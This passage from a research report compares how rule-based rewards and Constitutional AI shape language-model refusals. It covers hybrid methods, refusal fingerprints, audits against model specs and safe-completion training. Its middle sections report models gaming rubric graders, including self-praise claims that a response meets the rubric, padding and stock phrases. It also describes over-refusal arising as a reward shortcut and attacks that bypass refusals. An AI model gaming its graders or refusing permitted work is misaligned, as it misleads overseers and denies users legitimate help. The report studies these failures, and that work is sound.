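| Explanatory | 2.9 | 1 | −0.33 | 3 |
| Terse | 2.1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Judgmental | 1.2 | 3 | −0.32 | 2 |
| Compliant | 0.0 | 4 | −0.98 | 4 |

The two scales differ, so only the order of the responses can be compared, and the rule-based rewards for the judgmental and explanatory refusals are nearly tied. Neither column includes the helpfulness feedback that both methods use. Both methods rank the compliant answer last, but they rank the refusal styles differently, with the largest difference for the explanatory refusal.

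### The companies wanted different refusals

Mu and colleagues wanted bare refusals, while Bai and colleagues wanted refusals that explain the objection. Either group could have written the other's target into its own method, so this disagreement does not come from the mechanisms.

Suppose that, under OpenAI's rules, a refusal instead had to decline the request and explain the objection. The rules would still forbid judgmental language, but would no longer mention apologies, added content or the law. The grader might give the explanatory refusal 0.95 for declining, 0.95 for explaining, and still 0.50 for being judgmental. Its chance of being ideal is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.45. If every other outcome is unacceptable, the hand-set weights give it a score of 0.45 − 0.55/3, or about 0.27. The terse refusal explains nothing, so its score drops from 0.90 to about −0.31. The explanatory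 refusal now ranks first, even though the grader, classes and weights haven't changed.

The reverse change is just as easy to write, as a principle under which the feedback model would choose the response that apologizes briefly, states that it can't help and adds nothing. The high style score of OpenAI's medium human-data model is evidence that comparison and distillation can preserve this style. But people made those comparisons, so the result does not show that a feedback model would apply the standard equally well.

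Bai and colleagues expected that their method could also change a model's writing style, tone or personality, or make it add heavy caveats to certain kinds of advice. They proposed collecting AI feedback along dozens of separate "behavioral axes," which seems similar to using a list of propositions.

If one model learned from OpenAI's published rules and another from Anthropic's 2022 principles, they could refuse in different styles just because their instructions differ. An experiment comparing the mechanisms would have to give both methods the same target behavior.

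### The policy model doesn't read the rules

In the original reinforcement learning stage of each method, the policy model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a numerical reward. Its input includes neither the propositions nor the constitution. In Anthropic's first stage, the model that wrote the revisions was given the principles, but the fine-tuning examples contained only the conversation and the revised answer.

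The policy model learns the rules only from their effects on its scores. If legal warnings lower the reward, the score doesn't show whether the developer objects to lecturing, to length or to amateur legal advice. Two differently worded rules that produced the same scores on every response would train the same model. A principle's wording, including any reasons it gives, can affect this stage only by changing the feedback model's choices.

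### Hybrid methods

Later methods combine parts of both. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) object to drawing principles at random, which they compare to judging a cybercrime case by traffic law. For each pair of responses, a small model instead picks five rules from a pool of 100 safety rules, favoring those on which the responses differ most and those relevant to the prompt. A larger model then rates each response from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. These labels train a reward model, which PPO uses in the ordinary way. The judge answers narrow questions about each response separately, as in OpenAI's method, but its ratings are turned into comparison data and distilled into a reward model, as in Anthropic's.

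They also trained reward models on labels made in other ways and tested how often each model scored the better of two responses higher:

| Source of the labels | Overall safety score | Questions that models should not answer | Harmless questions with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected rules | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Five random rules | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
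| One overall preference from GPT-4 | 93.4 | 79.4 | 96.0 |

Selecting rules improved the reward model overall. It became better at favoring refusals of unsafe questions but slightly worse at favoring answers to harmless ones. Five randomly chosen rules did no better than a single broad judgment, but this comparison is confounded because GPT-4 made the broad judgments and Llama 3 70B applied the rules. Li and colleagues used their reward model to train two small chat models, whose scores on a general safety test rose by 2.6 and 0.7 points. They did not report how those models refused.

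*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) made the opposite combination. It trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, using a constitution judge directly as the reward. The constitution's five rules cover harm, honesty, gaming evaluations, favoring America and favoring certain cheeses, the last two chosen to make learning easy to measure. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads one answer along with the constitution and gives a verdict on each rule. In ordinary conversation, the reward is 1 if the answer breaks no rule and is helpful, and 0 otherwise. There is no reward model and the rules aren't weighted, so an answer can't make up for breaking one rule by doing well on the others.

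The judge's instructions also treat citing rules differently from explaining a refusal. When the harm rule requires a refusal, the judge accepts an open one even if it is "brief and offers no explanation or alternative." An answer that cites the model's own rules or values without being asked scores 0. The terse and explanatory refusals of the wifi request would probably both score 1, since the explanatory one mentions privacy and the law but not the model's own rules. Because the only scores are 0 and 1, the reward would then not favor either style.

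This model had more exposure to its rules than the policy models in the original methods had to theirs. Before reinforcement learning, Khursheed and colleagues trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution and on answers it had written with access to the constitution, so it learned the rules only partly from the reward stage.

### Are they two points on one scale?

Hybrids like these suggest that the two methods may be one method with different settings. On this view, the main difference is how much the written instructions leave to the judging model. "Contains a short apology" leaves almost nothing, a principle against preachy answers leaves more, and "do what's best for humanity" leaves almost everything.

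There is a mathematical argument for this view. Suppose the judge has a consistent score *s* for every response to a prompt, and prefers response A to response B with probability *p* = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B). A reward model that fits those preferences perfectly has

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_A - s_B$$

The preference model has recovered the judge's scores, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect which response is best. If *s* is OpenAI's weighted sum, then comparing responses and distilling the comparisons gives the same ranking, with the same gaps, as using the sum directly. In that case, the two methods differ only in their instructions.

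The argument works well for three of the five differences, since broad questions, unweighted trade-offs and open response types all give the judging model more discretion. But even discretion is not a single setting, because these three can vary separately. Implicit aggregation uses narrow criteria but lets the judge weigh them, and Anthropic's 2026 constitution combines broad judgment with seven absolute prohibitions.

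Scoring responses one at a time is equivalent to comparing them in pairs only if the judge is consistent. A language model might prefer the terse refusal to the judgmental one, the judgmental one to the explanatory one, and the explanatory one to the terse one. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. A judge's preference can also depend on which responses it sees together. For example, a mild fault can stand out more next to a perfect refusal.

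Distillation fits the scale worst. The argument holds only if the comparisons cover every kind of response the policy model will write, and more specific instructions don't guarantee that. The annotators who labeled data for OpenAI's always-refusing model had detailed guidelines for scoring refusals. The problem was the sample of responses, which a developer can get wrong however specific the instructions are.

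At least two separate choices are therefore involved:

| | Judgments used directly | Judgments distilled into a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | Mu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Broad principles or a constitution | Khursheed and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |

The two hybrids have opposite weak points, although a single scale would place both somewhere in the middle. Li and colleagues' reward model can misjudge responses unlike any in the comparisons it was trained on, however precise the rules are. Khursheed and colleagues' judge evaluates every new answer, but its verdict depends on its own interpretation of what counts as serious harm.

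## How each reward fails under heavy optimization

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that a reward model or grader scores too highly. These scoring errors may do little harm in a short training run, but a longer run gives the policy model more time to find and exploit them.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual training goal as the expected reward minus β times the policy model's drift from its starting point. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either of two responses to a prompt. If training reached the exact optimum, the ratio of their probabilities would be

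$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

where π(*y*) is the probability of a response and *r* is its reward. If the first response scores just 0.1 higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second when β is 0.1, and about 150 times as likely when β is 0.02. A slight preference for one phrase can therefore turn into a habit, whichever method produced the reward.

### Harshness and stock reassurance

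Bai and colleagues found that constitutional models trained for too long could respond too harshly to harmful prompts. The models could also tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of their answers to such prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model said no and, as Anthropic wanted, explained the harm that racism does. It then added reassurance the user hadn't asked for ("You are valued and worthy exactly as you are") and offered to listen if the user wanted to talk more.

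The team didn't trace the phrase's origin. One plausible explanation is that several principles favor kindness, such as one that calls for the response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. If warmer answers often won, the reward model would learn to score warmth higher, and the policy model could raise its score on almost any prompt by being warm. The reassuring answer may really have been better in any single comparison. The problem appears only across many conversations, which the feedback model never evaluates together.

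Bai and colleagues tried three remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, drew from 16 principles instead of using one, and replaced hard labels with soft ones (or clamped ones, when the feedback model reasoned first). All three seemed to help, but the team judged the quality and variety of the answers only qualitatively. They don't report how often the stock phrases appeared before and after, so it is unclear which remedy mattered most or whether any would keep working in a longer run.

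Comparisons may also have a weakness specific to refusals. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether superficial features, such as an apology or an offer to help with something else, sway language models that judge which of two responses is safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that, in those tests, apologetic language could flip the judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. If a feedback model is this easily swayed, a policy model could learn to apologize and then answer the harmful request. OpenAI's grader judges the apology and the disallowed content separately, so an apology can't make up for harmful instructions unless it also distorts the grader's judgment of the content.

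A refusal formula could spread during training the way another rewarded verbal habit did in ChatGPT. A reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favor metaphors about mythical creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

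### One sentence that satisfies every rule

OpenAI's rules for hard refusals would penalize both of Anthropic's failures, since judgmental language and extra content each lower the score. Each feature in the rules is also a probability, so it can't exceed 1 and a second apology adds almost nothing to the score, whereas a reward model's score has no such limit.

The more likely failure is that the model words every refusal the same way. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" satisfies all 14 propositions for a hard refusal, whether the user asked for malware or a bomb. No proposition rewards variety or a response to the particular request, so once the policy model has found such a sentence, the rules give it almost no incentive to try another. If the grader gives one wording a slightly higher probability of containing an apology, long training could make that wording replace the others. The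 helpful-only reward model might score a different sentence higher, but it could just as easily favor a single wording too.

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, this would hardly count as reward hacking, because the policy calls for a brief formula. The formula matters more if it spreads to harmless requests, and some evidence suggests that repetition encourages this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned models on refusals that combined a refusal statement with an explanation. Models trained on 15 different statements answered more harmless requests that looked harmful than models trained on one statement. Models trained only on the explanations answered even more. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what reinforcement learning would do.

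Mu and colleagues did not test their method under prolonged optimization. In the main experiments, the policy model saw each safety prompt only once, and they didn't measure how varied its refusals were. The few refusals printed in the paper don't show whether RBR training makes refusals less varied, because the RBR model repeated one sentence and the human-data model repeated another.

The "overoptimized" version, with its hand-set weights multiplied by ten, was the closest thing to a stress test. In the formula above, this increases the influence of the rules as much as dividing β by ten would. But that model still had only one pass through the prompts, and its style score was based on the training propositions, so the score could not show whether the model had exploited the grader's mistakes.

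A model can also learn to refuse as a shortcut to high reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that when a model was first trained with a safety reward on harmful prompts alone, its reasoning degenerated, its responses became much shorter, and it refused by default. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward improved the balance between safety and refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic both included harmless prompts, which gives their methods some protection against this failure.

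How much protection depends on the rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately built a reward that encourages over-refusal. On risky prompts, any refusal pattern earns 3 points and its absence costs 3. On harmless prompts, a refusal costs 1.5 and an answer earns 1.5. If a prompt has probability *p* of being risky, refusing pays better on average when

$$6p > 3(1 - p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

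A model trained on this reward would probably refuse even when a request is nearly twice as likely to be harmless as risky. Rule-based rewards could create the same incentive if they weighted hard refusals much more heavily than compliance.

### Longer training with rubrics

Better evidence on prolonged optimization comes from 2026 research on rubric-based reinforcement learning, which uses rewards similar to OpenAI's, mostly for medical and scientific questions. Two studies tracked how far the grader's scores drifted from those of stronger judges. The studies are not fully independent, because both come mainly from Scale AI and use rubrics from the same collection.

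*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and asked a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them. They counted the grader's verdict as wrong if all three judges rejected it.

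With the weak grader, the share of new verdicts that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They treated meeting part of a requirement as meeting all of it, gave credit for claims the response only implied, or accepted content that was merely on the right topic.

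A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. On medical questions, the same three judges preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The researchers suggest this happened because 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so a model could gain points by adding more.

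*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the stronger judge. Every 20 steps, both scored an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions from a separate benchmark. Both scores rose at first. At about step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training grader's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges couldn't explain why one score fell while the other rose. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

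Neither study controlled which mistakes the grader made. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did so by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature. They tested four features on two tasks and recorded the training step at which the policy model began to exploit each one:

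| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | Health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A set format | 301 | Not exploited |

Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones, or more common. The fastest case was blessing phrases in health conversations. These phrases resemble Anthropic's stock reassurance. The bonus was artificial, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy model can exploit a bias, but not how common such biases are in real graders.

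Self-praise also appeared without an artificial bonus. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric, then trained it on science questions. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for referring to the rubric or describing their own quality. One included a claim that it was at least 7,000 words long, ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria," and received full marks. When the researchers told the same grader to ignore such claims and regrade the flagged responses, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model whose warm-up instead used token-by-token guidance on its own responses rarely made such claims.

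### Dropping rubric items at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of its items at each training step. A trick that satisfies only one item earns nothing when that item is missing. Within each step, the grader still used the same items for every response to a prompt, so the scores remained comparable. The table shows averages for the 8-billion-parameter models late in training (steps 400 to 600). "Overclaimed" is the share of items that the training grader accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

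| Items dropped | Medical score, stronger judge | Medical, overclaimed | Science score, stronger judge | Science, overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. The best scores during training were similar, so stopping early would have achieved much of the same benefit. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the items was slightly worse than dropping none. The team ran each setting only once, and the gains on medical questions were small.

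Dropout works less well when rubric items are similar. If two items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar items together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the items that best distinguished between responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Late in training, the model without dropout wrote mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, while the dropout models' outputs stayed more varied.

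Constitutional AI chooses principles at random while the feedback model labels comparisons, but the finished reward model stays the same throughout reinforcement learning. The policy model can therefore exploit the same mistake in the reward model at every step.

### How much applies to short refusals

The padding problem probably doesn't carry over to OpenAI's hard refusals. Twelve of the 14 propositions describe things a response should leave out, whereas the medical rubrics mostly reward additions. A sentence announcing that a refusal is polite and follows the rules would lose points as extra content. The propositions are also simpler than many medical criteria, so a grader is less likely to accept a response that meets only half of one. OpenAI's largest grader matched human labels about 94% of the time, but that figure comes from ordinary responses, not from ones a policy model had optimized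 against the grader.

Carefully written rules may be harder to exploit in general. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for grading responses to questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. An attacking model then wrote unsupported answers that scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. On a harder subset of 45 questions, reference rubrics that followed the evidence were never exploited. The rates depend heavily on the model that checks for unsupported claims, and the experiment involved no training.

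For hard refusals, OpenAI's rules seem harder to exploit than a constitutional reward model, which can keep rewarding more warmth or more disapproval. No study appears to have trained models with both for long enough to check. The advantage is smaller for soft refusals, because one stock passage could supply all their required elements. The RBR model's published reply to a suicidal user includes "You're not alone; there are people who care about you," which is close to the reassurance that Anthropic's over-trained models repeated, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the RBR model did this habitually.

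Dropout wouldn't make hard refusals more varied, because a sentence that satisfies all 14 propositions also satisfies any subset of them. It could also be dangerous, because a training step that left out the proposition on disallowed content would weaken the penalty for harmful answers. A developer who wants variety would have to reward it, perhaps with a proposition that the refusal mentions what the user asked for. Even then, the policy model could learn a template such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with hacking wifi" and change only the name of the request.

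## Whether a model's refusals reveal how it was trained

The sample refusals in the two original papers are easy to tell apart. When asked for malicious code or a bomb, Mu and colleagues' RBR model gave only a short, one-sentence apology. Bai and colleagues' constitutional model answered a hateful question by explaining what was wrong with it. A reader who saw only these samples might conclude that rules produce terse refusals and constitutions produce explanations.

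The other models in the same papers undermine that conclusion, because they could also refuse tersely without having learned from rules. OpenAI's human-data model, which learned from annotators' ratings, refused in almost the same words as the RBR model. Anthropic's older human-feedback model replied "I'm sorry. I won't respond" to one question.

### Phrases that identify a model

Many models do have recognizable refusals. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, gave 2,000 harmful prompts to three small models with downloadable weights and counted how their safe responses began:

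| Model | Most common opening | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I can't accommodate that request" (249) | "I can't fulfill that request" (246) |
| Mistral 7B | "It's important to note that" (192) | "I'm an AI and I" (83) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "I'm sorry, but I cannot" (240) | "I'm really sorry, but I" (90) |

Llama's ten most common openings all started with "I can't" and appeared in more than half of its safe responses. Seven of Qwen's ten were apologies, while Mistral's openings were more varied.

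Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found the same two sentences from Llama using a different set of prompts. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label every refusal by its style and the reason it gave. OpenAI's GPT-4o was especially repetitive. About 145 of its refusals gave no reason, and 72% of those were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

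Such phrases are better for identifying a particular model than its family. Qwen3-8B apologized in 14% of its refusals, while the larger Qwen3-32B apologized in 61%. But the two sizes of Llama 3.1 in the same study hardly differed.

Models in the same family may have more in common internally than the wording of their refusals shows. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to trace modified copies of a model using refusal vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. The method identified copies accurately and found little similarity between unrelated families. Attacks meant to remove a model's safety training weakened the match, but the model could still be distinguished from unrelated ones. A match is good evidence of a model's ancestry, but two models with the same ancestor can have had very different safety training.

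### Models under conflicting instructions

Differences between developers also appear when a request brings two values into conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 such requests and tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One request, which brought fairness into conflict with profit, asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less. In more than 70,000 cases the models diverged sharply, with some favoring a value that others opposed.

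On the requests that divided the models most, Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, but they usually explained their concerns and suggested alternatives. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of refusing without elaboration. This is roughly what one would expect from the companies' published goals. However, Zhang and colleagues drew their list of values from conversations with Claude and mostly used Claude models as judges, which could exaggerate or hide some differences. They also warn that pretraining data and other parts of training may contribute to the differences.

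The same study shows why a refusal can be a poor guide even to a company's written policy. The team checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Cases where all five violated it were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios with the most disagreement. Many of those scenarios exposed contradictions in the document. For example, models are supposed to assume good intentions but also restrict risky information, so any response to a request for risky information with a plausible research use breaks one principle or the other. Three judge models agreed only moderately on which responses complied (0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

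### An audit against both companies' documents

A 2026 audit, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, tested models against each document statement by statement. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197. For each one, an AI auditor invented a situation and tried, over a long conversation, to get the model to break the rule. The violation rates for one recent model from each company were:

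| Model | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 2.5% |

Each model followed its own developer's document better. Some of the violations reflect real differences between the documents. For example, Sonnet 4.6 refused to help market tobacco and payday loans but helped gun stores and fossil fuel companies. Under the Model Spec, models should help with a tobacco business without moralizing, while Anthropic's constitution lets a model use more of its own judgment. A refusal like this is a fairly good clue to which document a model learned from.

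Overall violation rates are weaker evidence of how a model was trained. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out before Anthropic's new constitution, broke it 15.0% of the time, the same as GPT-5.2. That poor score fits the idea that training on the document matters. But GPT models also improved on their own document, with violations falling from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning. The researchers could not tell whether the gains came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognizing that they were being tested.

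The audit is also limited evidence about refusals because most of the statements concern other matters, such as honesty and following a business's instructions. In addition, Claude models ran the conversations and checked the suspected violations, so their interpretation of the rules may have favored other Claude models.

### Learning to refuse or learning one sentence

Two models can refuse equally often for different reasons. One may have become more likely to refuse in general, while the other has learned to repeat a particular sentence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) presents a measurement that distinguishes these cases.

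One study compared two ways of training a model to resist attacks, which are harmful requests altered to get past its refusals. An existing method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains the model to answer attacks with a set refusal and makes sample harmful answers less likely. The study's own method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), uses a frozen copy of the model that reads the request without the attack. Training moves the attacked model's probabilities toward the copy's at each token of the attacked model's response. The copy usually gives some probability to many different refusals, so the attacked model doesn't learn to give one set refusal.

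To measure the effect, Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected a fixed bank of texts and calculated how likely each trained model was to write them. For a request *x* and a text *c*, model *m* gets the score

$$\frac{\log P_m(c \mid x)}{T}$$

where *P_m*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers the request with the first *T* tokens of the text, and *T* is at most 16. This is the average log-probability per token. Subtracting the original model's score for the same text shows what training changed. Because the texts are fixed, the result doesn't depend on which responses each model happens to write.

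The bank contained the model's own most common refusals, other models' common refusals, 24 generic refusals and a set of harmful answers. If a model has learned to refuse in general, it should give all the refusals a higher probability than before. If it has learned only one sentence, it should give that sentence a higher probability and the rest a lower one.

| Model and training | Own refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
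|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama, fine-tuning on set refusals | +0.63 | −0.35 | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| Llama, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |

An increase of 4.03 makes each token of the sentence about 56 times as likely on average. The Qwen model trained with DAT had learned "Sorry, I can't do that." and had become far less likely to refuse in any other way. Its 100,000 responses to harmful requests included 268 distinct texts, one of which made up 99.7% of the responses. The ASD version produced 99,981 distinct texts. Yet when the researchers sent 100 harmful requests without an attack, each model gave a harmful answer to only one of them, even after many tries, so counting refusals alone would show almost no difference between the models.

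The difference appeared when the researchers forced a model to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer. After eight forced tokens, the DAT model never refused directly and mostly stopped or produced meaningless repetition. The ASD model still often went back to refusing.

Variety did not prevent over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless questions, the original Qwen model complied with 84%, the DAT version with 50% and the ASD version with 31%. The fine-tuning experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* suggest that repeating a stock sentence may encourage over-refusal, but a model can over-refuse badly without one.

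Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test rule-based rewards or Constitutional AI. A model trained on OpenAI's 2024 rules would probably look more like the DAT model, because those rules favor short, formulaic refusals. But ordinary fine-tuning on fixed refusals produced a mild version of the same pattern, and OpenAI's human-data model also repeated one sentence in the paper's examples. So the measurement can show how narrow a model's refusals have become, but not which kind of reward narrowed them. It also requires token probabilities from both the trained model and the original, which outsiders generally can't get for Claude or GPT models.

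### OpenAI's changing methods and goals

OpenAI has since changed both its training method and the refusals it wants. In late 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, which it used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues describe how the method teaches them to reason about safety policy:

1. A training program adds the relevant policy text to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
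2. A reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also has the policy text removes examples with unsafe answers.
3. The program takes the policy text out of the prompt. The model being trained learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. In the original versions of rule-based rewards and Constitutional AI, the model being trained learned the rules only through their effects on its training examples and scores. With deliberative alignment, the model also learns to recall the rules in its reasoning.

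The refusal itself may not show this difference. In the pyrotechnics example, o3 reasoned that "Under policy we must refuse" before it gave its terse refusal. Someone who saw only the answer could easily mistake it for the result of a rule-based reward.

Mentions of policy in a model's answers also reveal little about how it was trained. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the main reason given was the model's own rules in only 3% to 5% of refusals from GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, compared with 21% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

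In August 2025, OpenAI described safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5. The method keeps the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model three kinds of response instead of two: a full answer, a partial answer at a safe level of detail, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. Three of its developers, Alec Helyar, Alex Beutel and Andrea Vallone, had also worked on rule-based rewards.

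The policy also changed. Under the old policy, a model refused if a prompt asked for anything close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, refusal depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable set of steps. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

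In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores a response's helpfulness *h* and another scores its safety *s*, both from 0 to 1. The total reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative. Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero always gets zero reward. OpenAI's earlier method added rewards together, so a very helpful but dangerous answer could get the highest total if the safety weights were too small.

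Here are plausible scores for the four responses to "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?":

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Terse | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Judgmental | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Compliant | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The earlier example of a reward model trained on constitutional comparisons had the same order. OpenAI's 2024 rules ranked the terse refusal first. If a new model refused the wifi request with an explanation, that would be consistent with either company's training.

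Multiplying helpfulness by safety can also favor borderline answers. One with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 would earn 0.45, slightly more than the fully safe explanation. Whether this is a problem depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers.

### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions with refusal training in two ways. The first comparison was between two experimental models with the same architecture and the same training apart from safety. The second was between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. In both comparisons, human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

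| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In a separate automated evaluation, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 points on clearly malicious ones. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also usually less serious. On biology prompts, the grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

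In the experimental pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts also rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The human reviewers had no such rule and still preferred the safe completions.

This experiment provides some of the best evidence that safety training changes refusal style, because the two models were otherwise so similar. But OpenAI changed the policy, the example answers and the reward together, so the experiment can't show how much the reward contributed.

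It is also unclear whether OpenAI still uses rule-based rewards. Yuan and colleagues mention them only as related work, but they are compatible with the new method, since a list of narrow propositions could help produce the safety score.

### Convergence between the companies

Li, Wang and colleagues' study shows how much OpenAI's refusals changed over this period. The percentages below are shares of each model's refusals:

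| Model | No reason given | Ethical reason | Apologizes | Offers other help | Provides other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 8% | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 73% | 40% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 87% | 4% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 89% | 40% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 92% | 1% | 71% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 21% | 0% | 33% | 7% |

GPT-5.3's refusals resemble Claude Opus 4.6's much more than GPT-4o's. Whether a refusal includes an apology is a better clue to the model's age than to its developer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, and by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

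The percentages are approximate because each model refused a different subset of the prompts and GPT-5.5's labels didn't always match those of human annotators. But errors of a few points wouldn't change the overall finding. OpenAI moved toward explained refusals, which Anthropic had wanted since 2022, and there is no sign that it adopted Constitutional AI.

### Working backward from a refusal

Mu and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how much a terse refusal says about the reward. Their medium RBR model gave an ideal terse refusal to 76.7% of the prompts that called for one, and the human-data model to 93.8%. Suppose someone picks one of the two models at random, sends it such a prompt and gets an ideal refusal. The probability that it came from the RBR model is

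$$\frac{0.767}{0.767 + 0.938} \approx 0.45$$

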